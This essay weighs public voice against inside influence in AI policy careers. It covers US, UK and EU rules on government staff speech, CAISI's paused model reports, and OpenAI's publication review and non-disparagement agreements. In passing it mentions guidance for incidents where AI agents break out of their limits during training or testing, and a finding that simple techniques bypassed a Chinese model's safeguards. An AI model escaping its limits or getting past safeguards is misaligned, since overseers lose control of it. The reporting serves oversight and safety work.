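# Giving up public voice for inside influence in government and AI company policy roles

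## The choice, and what career advisers say about it

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments and companies should control the development and use of artificial intelligence. People do this work in government departments, legislatures, AI companies, think tanks, universities and campaign groups, and many move between these places more than once in a career. Some of these jobs leave people free to publish, while others restrict publishing but put them close to decision-makers.

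Suppose a think-tank researcher has spent three years writing a newsletter that officials and journalists read. The researcher then gets two policy job offers, one from a government department and one from a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). Either job would probably end the newsletter, or at least make it blander.

The researcher would give up public voice, which is the ability to publish, comment, sign letters and criticise under one's own name, and to be believed when doing so. Being believed is part of the definition because permission to speak is worth little without it. A company may let its staff praise its safety record, for example, but outsiders need not take the praise seriously. In exchange, the researcher hopes to gain inside influence, which is the effect a person has on decisions through a job in the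 institution that makes them.

### The jobs

Political appointees are officials whom an administration chooses and can dismiss at any time, and they usually leave when it does. The US executive branch has roughly 4,000 of them, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Career civil servants stay when the administration changes, and they mostly carry out policy whose direction appointees set. Congressional staffers work for one member of Congress or for a committee, nearly always on one party's side, and committee staff draft more of the laws. At a frontier AI company, a policy researcher may help write the internal rules for testing and releasing models, study how people could misuse them, or deal with governments on the company's behalf.

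A think-tank fellow researches policy from outside and publishes the results. Of all these people, the fellow has the most freedom in what to write but is furthest from any decision. *The US AI policy landscape* quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive of the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, as saying that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged on getting policy implemented.

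Even the fellow does not use all of that freedom. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's interview *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs a think tank on energy and poverty, says most of his policy work consists of one- or two-page memos, each written for a particular official and never made public. He sometimes sees "a zero-sum tradeoff between being well known and being effective", because an adviser who publicly embarrasses an official loses that official for good. He does think outsiders have one real advantage over government staff, the freedom to think big.

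### How people lose a public voice

Sometimes a contract or a law, such as one protecting classified information, forbids people from speaking publicly. People who have held a security clearance to see classified information may have to send their manuscripts to the government for prepublication review, a check for secrets, even after they leave their jobs.

Informal discouragement is probably more common than prohibition. A manager frowns at a blog post, the communications team asks for another week, or the writer cuts a paragraph because a colleague would have to defend it in a meeting. Moss's quiet memos are another example, since no rule requires Moss to keep quiet. This leaves no documents, so outsiders can't measure it, and after a year or two the writer may not notice it either.

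Readers can also withhold trust from a writer because of the writer's employer, an effect we can call the affiliation discount. It applies even to people whom no rule binds, and it should be largest when the writer's opinion suits the employer. It applies to career advice too. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky. A note adds that Karnofsky cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to the president of Anthropic, so readers can decide how much to discount what they read.

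Some of these losses end with the job. For example, an employee who needs a manager's approval to publish no longer needs it after leaving. Others continue because the person still has a duty to protect classified information, a promise not to criticise a former employer, shares in the company, or a reputation as somebody's former spokesperson. These lasting losses deserve more weight in the decision than they usually get, because a restriction with no end date is harder to plan for than two years of silence.

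The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this kind of situation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave makes a complaint more powerful, but when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most effectively leave first.

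Voice in AI policy further divides into complaints inside the organisation and criticism in public. Someone who takes an inside job mostly gives up public criticism for internal complaints. These can work when enough people make them at once. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that halted the company's use of AI for military targeting, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a review of careers in campaigning. The halt was not permanent, as Google later announced full cooperation with the US government on the use of its models for "all lawful purposes".

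Hirschman also saw that exit is different when people must go on living with what the organisation does. Unlike a customer who changes banks, someone who resigns from an AI company over safety still has to live with the models it releases, and may well resign in order to criticise the company from outside. They can do that only if they are free to speak after leaving, which is why restrictions that outlast the job matter so much.

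### The advice on government jobs

In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to work in government. The first is that carrying out an idea is often harder than having it, because someone has to settle the details, coordinate several agencies and write text that withstands scrutiny. The second is that chances to change policy come and go quickly, so it helps to be inside already. 80,000 Hours also argues that even junior people can make a large difference, because decision makers often defer to their staff and to agency experts.

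The review's cautionary example is the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl kept pushing deaths up through 2022. This is good evidence that a popular law can fail to solve the problem it was meant to address, but weaker evidence for working inside government, because an outside critic could have pointed out the fentanyl problem just as well.

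The argument from timing is stronger. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which vastly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, too little time for anyone to find a government job and learn it. But *The US AI policy landscape* also gives the example of COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. Those specialists needed to have expertise, contacts and a reputation already, which people can build by writing a good newsletter as well as by working in government.

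80,000 Hours weighs these benefits against long hours, low job security, high turnover, dependence on whichever party holds power, burnout, and a higher risk of doing accidental harm than in most other governance careers. It doesn't list limits on speech, but one of the accidental harms is related to them. A person in government may give the impression that somebody is managing the risks of AI when nobody is, and an official who can't publicly contradict the government's position is badly placed to correct that impression.

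The organisation's other guides are much the same on this point. *The US AI policy landscape* covers clearances, party ties, slow hiring, pay and exhaustion in White House, agency and congressional jobs. It treats publishing as a credential and as something think tanks do. Its closest remark to a warning is that White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they personally think. In its 2023 general review of AI governance careers, 80,000 Hours lists six difficulties of government work, including slow progress and modest pay, none of which concerns publishing.

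The omission is understandable, because much of this advice is for people who are starting out or changing careers, and they have few readers to lose. But for the researcher with the newsletter, the advice leaves out what may be the main drawback.

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), which the November 2025 guide replaced, tries to quantify inside influence by dividing the federal government's discretionary budget (the part that Congress sets each year) by the number of people at each level. The result was about $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $425 million for each political appointee. The method counts the same money several times over, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged, and much of what governments do costs little anyway.

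In the interviews behind that article, most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could name a large good effect they had had, and more often than not it was helping to stop a harmful policy. 80,000 Hours could not vet these stories, and probably no one could, because a blocked policy leaves little public record and the person who stopped it is often not free to describe it.

### The advice on company jobs

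80,000 Hours is much more guarded about working at frontier AI companies. Its verdict in that review, which it substantially updated in August 2024, is "it's complicated". The attractions it lists are access to stronger models, more computing power and good colleagues, along with experience that helps in almost any later job. Its main objection is that most roles speed up the building of dangerous systems. Unlike the government reviews, this one properly discusses how these jobs can reduce a person's independence.

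A job at one of these companies may create a conflict of interest or limit what a person can do after leaving. The review's example is OpenAI, which until May 2024 used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. That practice has ended, but 80,000 Hours thinks other kinds of pressure remain possible. It adds that governments and independent testers of AI models may hesitate to hire somebody from a company, especially somebody who still owns part of it. 80,000 Hours was more optimistic in 2019, when it preferred company policy jobs to similarly senior ones in Washington, partly because it expected the later move into government to be fairly easy.

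Other problems develop during the job. High pay, and packages that reward staying, make some people leave later than they think they should. People's views also drift towards those of their colleagues, for reasons they would not endorse if they saw them clearly. This drift is a harder problem for public voice than any contract, because a person who has adopted the company's view no longer has any criticism to publish.

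80,000 Hours also says that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions, a common reason for joining, "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. An employee who sees something harmful can organise internal complaints, blow the whistle or resign, as some safety-focused OpenAI staff did in spring 2024, but in many cases this will make no difference or will backfire. Criticism carries more weight from a high performer, so 80,000 Hours advises employees to spend nearly all their time doing the job well and to choose carefully which issues to contest.

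It suggests keeping friends outside the company, staying in touch with the wider AI safety community and saving enough money to be able to quit. These sensible remedies protect a person's judgement and ability to leave, but not the ability to speak after leaving, which depends on what the person has signed.

### Writing before the job

The same advisers tell candidates to make themselves known by writing. 80,000 Hours recommends writing online about AI policy as a way into government. ChinaTalk's *Policy*, an early-career guide that 80,000 Hours sponsored, calls writing online the surest route to a first policy job, because there are more applicants than openings and employers want to see how a person thinks. One of its examples is Dean Ball, who wrote a newsletter before taking a White House job.

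Nathan Lambert, interviewed by ChinaTalk, gives a reason to keep writing after taking an inside job. He says work inside a company wins promotions, but a reputation outside it means another job is always available. In Hirschman's terms, public voice makes exit easier. An employee who stops writing slowly loses that advantage, along with some of the force behind any complaint made inside the company.

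The opposing worry is that old posts will block an appointment, but ChinaTalk advises readers to discount it heavily as long as they avoid personal attacks. It cites Neera Tanden as the exception, because her nomination to run the White House budget office failed in 2021 after senators objected to tweets attacking them. For reassurance, it points to JD Vance, who wondered in 2016 whether Donald Trump was America's Hitler and later became Trump's vice president.

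These examples are weak evidence, because candidates whom a vetter quietly dropped are harder to find than people who wrote and got in. Successful newsletter writers are also likely to favor newsletters, and ChinaTalk itself warns that nearly everyone advises others to do what they did. 80,000 Hours is more careful. It recommends Twitter and Substack as a showcase for would-be campaigners, but tells anyone who may apply to government or Congress to expect scrutiny of their social media. It also notes that moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse. Someone unsure which to do first might therefore take the government job before campaigning loudly, and publish careful analysis at any stage.

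Party ties are a clearer risk to a government career than policy writing. 80,000 Hours warns that past association with one party, including donations, effectively locks a person into that party for many roles and may rule out political appointments while the other party holds the presidency. *The US AI policy landscape* adds smaller signals, such as registering with a party or joining a partisan student group, which help with one party and hurt with the other, especially where vetting is strict. Civil service posts are formally nonpartisan, although some analysts argue that recent Trump administration policies bring political vetting into hiring for them as well. 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2019 that serving as a political appointee can also hurt a person's chances under the next administration of the other party.

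Ian Hogarth's case shows that public writing and public office can fit together well. Hogarth, a British technology investor, had invested in more than 50 AI companies and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling on AI companies to slow their race towards what he called "God-like AI". He urged them to cooperate, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight, according to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). On 18 June the government announced that he would chair its new AI taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, with an initial £100 million to spend (UK government press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

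The timing does not prove that the essay got Hogarth the job. The press release emphasises his business experience and his annual report and does not mention the essay. But the essay, though widely read and alarming, did not prevent his appointment. It surely helped that he had criticised companies rather than the government that hired him, and that he was asking for the sort of oversight it wanted to provide. He also agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build large AI models or safety tools for them, which removed one obvious reason to distrust him.

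He kept speaking in public after he took office, but about different things. In an interview for TIME's September profile, *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he said the taskforce would prioritize near-term risks such as cyberattacks, although his essay had warned about superintelligent AI. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Two months later Hogarth declined to tell TIME what access, if any, the government had secured. Readers can't tell from the interview whether a rule, an unfinished negotiation or ordinary caution kept him quiet.

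## What government jobs do to public speech

On paper, US federal employees have more freedom to publish than many of them think. Four bodies of law set the limits, and one example can illustrate all four. A career civil servant works as an analyst at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests frontier AI models. The analyst wants to publish an essay, written at home and without pay, arguing that the government keeps too much of its AI testing secret.

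### Ethics rules

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (1992) bind everyone who works for an executive agency, including political appointees, temporary advisers and people on loan from state governments or other organisations. Congressional staff are not covered and instead follow chamber rules and limits set by the member or committee they work for.

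Section 2635.807, the rule that writers ask about most, bars employees from taking outside pay for writing that relates to their official duties. This includes anything that deals largely with the employee's assignments of the past year or with a current agency policy. For senior political appointees, the bar extends to the agency's whole subject area. The rule does not apply to unpaid writing, so the analyst could give the essay to a magazine for free but could not accept $500 for it, or royalties on a book that grew out of it.

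In 1989, Congress barred federal employees from taking fees for any article or speech, even one unrelated to their work. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the ban for most civil servants. The plaintiffs included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion.

The rules also let the analyst mention the CAISI job as one biographical detail among several, but not use it to suggest that the government endorses the essay. In a scientific or professional journal, the job title may appear more prominently if it comes with a clear disclaimer. A disclaimer is sensible elsewhere too.

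The limit on using nonpublic information matters more. The analyst may not improperly use anything learned through the job that the government has not released, such as test results or what a company revealed about an unreleased model. A criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, also protects the companies' confidential data. An analyst who can't mention unpublished tests will write a weaker essay on testing policy than they otherwise could, and critics outside government may not realise why.

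The analyst can ask an agency ethics official for advice. An employee who discloses all the relevant facts and follows the advice in good faith can't be disciplined under these rules. But the conversation isn't protected by attorney-client privilege, and asking alerts the agency to the essay. The Code of Federal Regulations lets agencies add their own stricter rules, so the analyst would need to check the Commerce Department's as well. Penalties range from a reprimand to removal. The standards stop applying when the job ends, but confidentiality agreements may continue to apply.

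### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act of 1939 limits partisan activity by nearly all civilian executive branch employees, except the president and vice president. These employees may not campaign for or against a party or candidate while on duty or in a government building, use their office to affect an election, or run for partisan office. They may not solicit political donations even in their free time, with a narrow exception for some union funds.

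Most employees may still campaign, donate and endorse candidates on their own time. Career members of the Senior Executive Service, who hold the top civil service posts, and staff of agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) may not work in partisan campaigns, even on their own time.

Criticising a policy is not partisan activity under the Act, even if the president behind it is running for re-election. The analyst's essay could therefore break the Act only if it argued for voting a particular way, and even then it would probably be lawful if the analyst wrote and posted it off duty and away from the office. These limits no longer apply once the analyst leaves the job.

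### Security clearances

Clearance rules last much longer. Everyone who gets access to classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. The signer promises not to reveal classified information without authority and, when unsure whether something is classified, to check with an official before disclosing it. This promise lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. A person who has signed only this form does not have to submit every manuscript for prepublication review.

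People sign Form 4414 when they receive access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that the government restricts to named groups of readers because it could expose sources or methods. The form requires them, for life, to submit for review anything they plan to publish, including fiction, that contains or purports to contain such information or describes activities related to it. The agency should answer within 30 working days, but if it misses that deadline, the writer does not automatically have permission to publish. Some agencies go further. The CIA, for example, requires its current and former staff to submit nearly everything they write about intelligence.

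The courts have backed the government's power to review former employees' writing before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information. Five former national security employees later challenged the review systems of four agencies, complaining of vague standards and long delays. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit relied on *Snepp* to reject their claim in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021).

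If the CAISI analyst has signed only Standard Form 312, the essay needs no review as long as it plainly contains nothing classified. If the analyst has also signed Form 4414, whether it needs review depends on the essay's argument. An essay about how the NSA tests AI models might well describe activities related to compartmented intelligence, so the analyst would be wise to submit it. A six-week wait for review is long for an essay about this month's policy. The analyst will face the same question with every essay on the subject after leaving government.

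### The First Amendment

The constitutional right to free speech gives government employees some protection against punishment by their employer for what they say. The main test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher for writing a letter to a newspaper criticising the board's spending. Courts first ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, they weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. The employer's interest tends to count for more when the employee works closely on the policy in question, because the speech is more likely to damage trust at work.

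In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, had written a memo warning his supervisors that a search warrant rested on false statements, and said they retaliated against him.

The analyst's private essay would probably count as citizen speech on a matter of public concern, and whether it was protected would then depend on how much disruption CAISI could show. A memo to the analyst's manager making the same argument would have no First Amendment protection if writing such memos is part of the job. Advocates of inside influence usually advise people to raise objections internally, so this lack of protection is a problem for their case. Whistleblower law fills some of the gap by protecting disclosures of illegality,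 gross mismanagement and serious dangers to the public, but it mostly doesn't protect disagreement with a lawful policy.

### When staff dissent anyway

Under these rules, the analyst could probably publish if they took some care over sources and titles. But recent events suggest that a lawful essay could still end the analyst's career in government.

On 30 June 2025, more than 170 employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed their names to a public declaration accusing its leaders of ignoring science and favouring polluters. About 100 others signed anonymously. Within days the agency put about 140 signatories on leave while it investigated them, objecting among other things that they had signed with their official titles. By the end of August it had dismissed at least seven and suspended others without pay. Several of the dismissed employees appealed on First Amendment grounds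 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' cases.

Agencies respond to dissent differently. Staff at the National Institutes of Health had published a similar declaration three weeks earlier. Their director replied that respectful dissent was productive and later met some of them, although the institutes put one of the organisers on leave that November. An employee deciding whether to sign cannot know how their agency will react. Even a signatory who eventually wins an appeal has lost months of work and pay, and colleagues will have seen it happen. The analyst can remove the agency's easiest objection by signing without a job title.

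A newer rule further weakens protections for career staff. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued the final Schedule Policy/Career rule in February 2026, and it took effect in March. It creates a category for career posts that influence policy. Agencies can dismiss people in these posts without the usual procedures, and those dismissed cannot appeal to the Board. The office expected about 50,000 posts to qualify, roughly 2% of the federal workforce. No post enters the category until the president places it there by executive order. Unions have challenged the rule in court.

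The rule forbids dismissing people for their party or for failing to support the president personally. But it allows dismissal for obstructing presidential directives, and it leaves agencies to enforce whistleblower protections against themselves. An agency could easily describe an analyst's critical essay as obstruction, and the analyst would have few places to contest that. Anyone considering a federal AI policy job should ask whether the post is in the new category or likely to be moved into it.

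### The halt to CAISI's reports

An agency can also silence its staff by keeping their official work private. CAISI had been the main public source of government findings about AI models. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns. In May, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

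On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. A week later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

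According to Gizmodo, the directive followed growing worry that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose which model to steal or misuse. It might also reveal the government's tests, which developers or foreign states could then prepare for. Companies may also share more before a release if they know the findings will stay private. These are good reasons to withhold some details, and perhaps to delay whole reports until a company has fixed a weakness, but weaker reasons to withhold every finding indefinitely.

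The first objection in Congress came from a member of the president's own party, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina, who wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign theft and sabotage of AI models were real risks. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow secrecy where the government can justify it. He also noted that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

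In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected to a narrower omission (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cited reporting that CAISI's latest evaluations had left these findings out. He asked the commerce secretary to justify the reported block on publication and to say whether CAISI would test for propaganda in future, with a reply due by 1 September.

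By the time Khanna wrote, CAISI was publishing again, at least about Chinese models. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nine days after completing it. The assessment found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, and that its safeguards allowed it to help build cyberattacks. The full report's stated scope was capabilities, security and safeguards, which is consistent with Khanna's complaint about propaganda.

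Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A third assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, followed on 17 September.

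CAISI has also published guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The last practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is to share information publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, a private company, published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI.

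CAISI is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose list of releases shows three model assessments since June, all of Chinese models, and no separate report on an American one. An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), therefore goes too far in stating that the unit "has stopped publishing its research". Separate reports on American models were already rare. The clearest example on the list is a joint test with Britain from before June 2025, when the unit was still called the AI Safety Institute. Outsiders can't tell whether officials lifted the June directive, exempted Chinese models from it or never meant it to cover them.

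The simplest security argument does not explain this pattern well. Attackers can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards, so a public report on its hacking skills is at least as useful to them as one on an American model that its developer controls. A better defence is that CAISI tests American models through confidential access that companies can withdraw, while it owes Chinese developers no confidentiality. This explains the pattern, but it also means the public gets the least official information about the models whose makers the US government can most easily influence.

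Companies have filled some of the gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never succeeded against protected Claude models. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude. The result may be sound, but their affiliation gives readers a reason to discount it that they would not have with a government report.

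A decision not to release a report also limits what its analysts can write under their own names, because unpublished results remain nonpublic information. The analysts also lose published work that would have shown future employers what they can do.

Other signs point towards tighter control. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI. Its job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risky capabilities, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Two former officials, who insisted on anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will lead to altered or muted findings,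 while others hope it will bring more money and attention. Around the same time, the administration declined to give key documents about its testing system to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code requires them to serve governments of any party impartially and not to disclose official information without authority. The duty not to disclose continues after they leave. Staff also need the department's approval to publish work that draws on official information or experience, and those in senior grades may not take part in national politics.

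The institute publishes a lot of technical research, so a scientist there can build a public record through official work. But a personal essay attacking the government's AI testing policy would be much harder to clear than the American analyst's essay, because British rules put more weight on ministers' confidence in their officials. A candidate who mainly wants to publish research, rather than criticise policy, may be better off in London than in Washington.

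European Union officials, including those in the Commission's AI Office, have a right to free expression under Article 17a of the EU Staff Regulations, subject to loyalty and impartiality. Officials who plan to publish on the EU's work must tell their institution beforehand. The institution then has 30 working days to object in writing, and must show that the text could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in time, the official may publish. Until 2004, officials needed permission. Bernard Connolly, a Commission economist, published a book attacking European monetary union without permission in 1995. The Commission dismissed him, and the EU's highest court upheld the dismissal in 2001. An AI Office official who wanted to publish the analyst's essay would now benefit from the institution's deadline and a presumption in favour of publishing, but the duty of loyalty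 would still make a harsh attack risky.

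## What AI company jobs do to public speech

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private employers, so what AI company staff may publish depends mainly on their contracts and on what their managers will approve. If the researcher with the newsletter is leaning towards the company job, the documents to ask for before accepting are the publication policy and the agreement the company gives departing staff.

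### Publication review

Nearly every technology company makes its staff promise to keep its secrets. At a frontier AI company, these include unreleased models, security weaknesses and product plans. Research and writing by staff also go through publication review, the company's approval process. A reviewer can hold up a paper even if it contains nothing confidential, because it might embarrass the company, create legal trouble or contradict what its lobbyists are telling a legislature.

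Miles Brundage worked under such a process for more than six years at OpenAI. He led its policy research and later advised its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But for him the constraints had "become too much". He found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because OpenAI was so prominent and people reviewed its publications from so many angles.

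Brundage did not accuse anyone of suppressing a finding, but a review process can reduce how much a person publishes by making each paper take longer, even if it rejects nothing. He also complained that he had no time for research he thought important.

His second reason was bias. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation whose people he worked with every day, and he thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the money involved. The job especially weakened the argument Brundage most wanted to make to policymakers, that AI was improving quickly and they should act sooner, because people often dismiss that warning as hype when it comes from an AI company.

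The post probably understates his frustration. He was still an employee when he published it, and he thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Kwon, now its chief strategy officer, for comments on earlier drafts.

Brundage left OpenAI, but he thought most people offered a job there should take it, especially to work on safety or security. He thought policy research was more often better done outside, though he also wanted some people inside to push for good policy positions. This distinction is sensible because safety researchers often need unreleased models and can change how the company trains and tests them. Writing a paper on how governments should regulate AI companies usually requires less confidential information, but the paper will persuade only readers who trust its author.

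Brundage expected to lose some information by leaving, but judged that the public record was good enough. In 2024 he saw no large gap between the companies' internal models and those on sale. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, so a policy researcher who leaves now gives up more information than Brundage did.

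The case of Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, comes closer to suppression, though the evidence is second-hand. He left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there, according to a Wired report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In a parting message to colleagues, he reportedly described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Four anonymous people told Wired that OpenAI had grown more guarded about research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Cunningham declined to comment.

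Kwon replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world has to take responsibility for the results and build solutions as well as publish research. His reply fairly describes a company's priorities, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can build solutions and still publish unwelcome findings.

OpenAI's economists have kept publishing. In a 2026 study, which Morningstar covered, they found that 18% of US jobs faced a relatively higher near-term risk of elimination, and that even these jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to disappear. That may well be right, but if a company screens out unwelcome results, its papers can all be accurate and still give a misleading picture overall, and outsiders can't see what is missing. Cunningham now studies AI capabilities and how to measure them at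 METR, an independent evaluator, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, so his departure has not obviously given the public the economic research he reportedly found hard to publish.

People who aren't employees can also be pressured over what they publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had berated Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

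### OpenAI's exit agreements

Publication review ends when an employee leaves, but OpenAI's exit agreements were meant to last for life. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from revealing that they had made the promise.

OpenAI enforced this through equity. Much of its employees' pay came as units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and company documents let OpenAI cancel units a person had already earned. It could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could sell their units for cash. Someone who refused to sign therefore risked losing pay for work already done.

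Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to the *New York Times*.

After Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, including some that Altman had signed. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

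OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but the threat alone was enough to discourage criticism. The secrecy did further damage, because anyone who noticed before May 2024 that few former employees criticised OpenAI could not have known that a contract might be the reason. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements in some severance deals. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that people who had signed one were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against anyone raising safety concerns.

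The agreements did not silence everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) recounts that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned that May and wrote on Twitter that the company was neglecting safety and had given his team too few resources. Kokotajlo also made the sort of remark the agreement would have prevented. In August 2024 he told Fortune that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained. He thought the others had left by "individually giving up" rather than in a coordinated way.

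In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn", which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) discusses. They asked AI companies to abandon agreements that bar criticism about risks and to let staff take concerns to the public when internal processes fail. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

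### Dean Ball and the affiliation discount

Dean Ball, who had a newsletter before his White House job, dealt with most of these problems before he joined OpenAI. On 6 July 2026 he became head of Strategic Futures, a new team that works on the company's frontier AI policy and its internal governance. He announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit the newsletter, his X account or his forthcoming book, and that he could publicly disagree with the company's leaders. He would not have taken the job without that independence.

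Ball made exceptions for future products, other confidential plans and litigation involving OpenAI. The litigation exception could be broad, since publishers have sued OpenAI over copyright and he might have to avoid that subject. Still, few employees are publicly given terms this generous. Kwon, to whom the team reports, told Axios that he and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*).

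Within two weeks of starting at OpenAI, Ball wrote that his old way of posting on X had become unworkable. He blamed hostility towards his employer, not censorship. His contract left him free to speak, but many of the people replying no longer treated him as an independent writer. This is an unusually clear case of the affiliation discount, because the contract had ruled out censorship, the most obvious alternative explanation. However, this is Ball's own account, and people who reply on X are not a fair sample of his readers.

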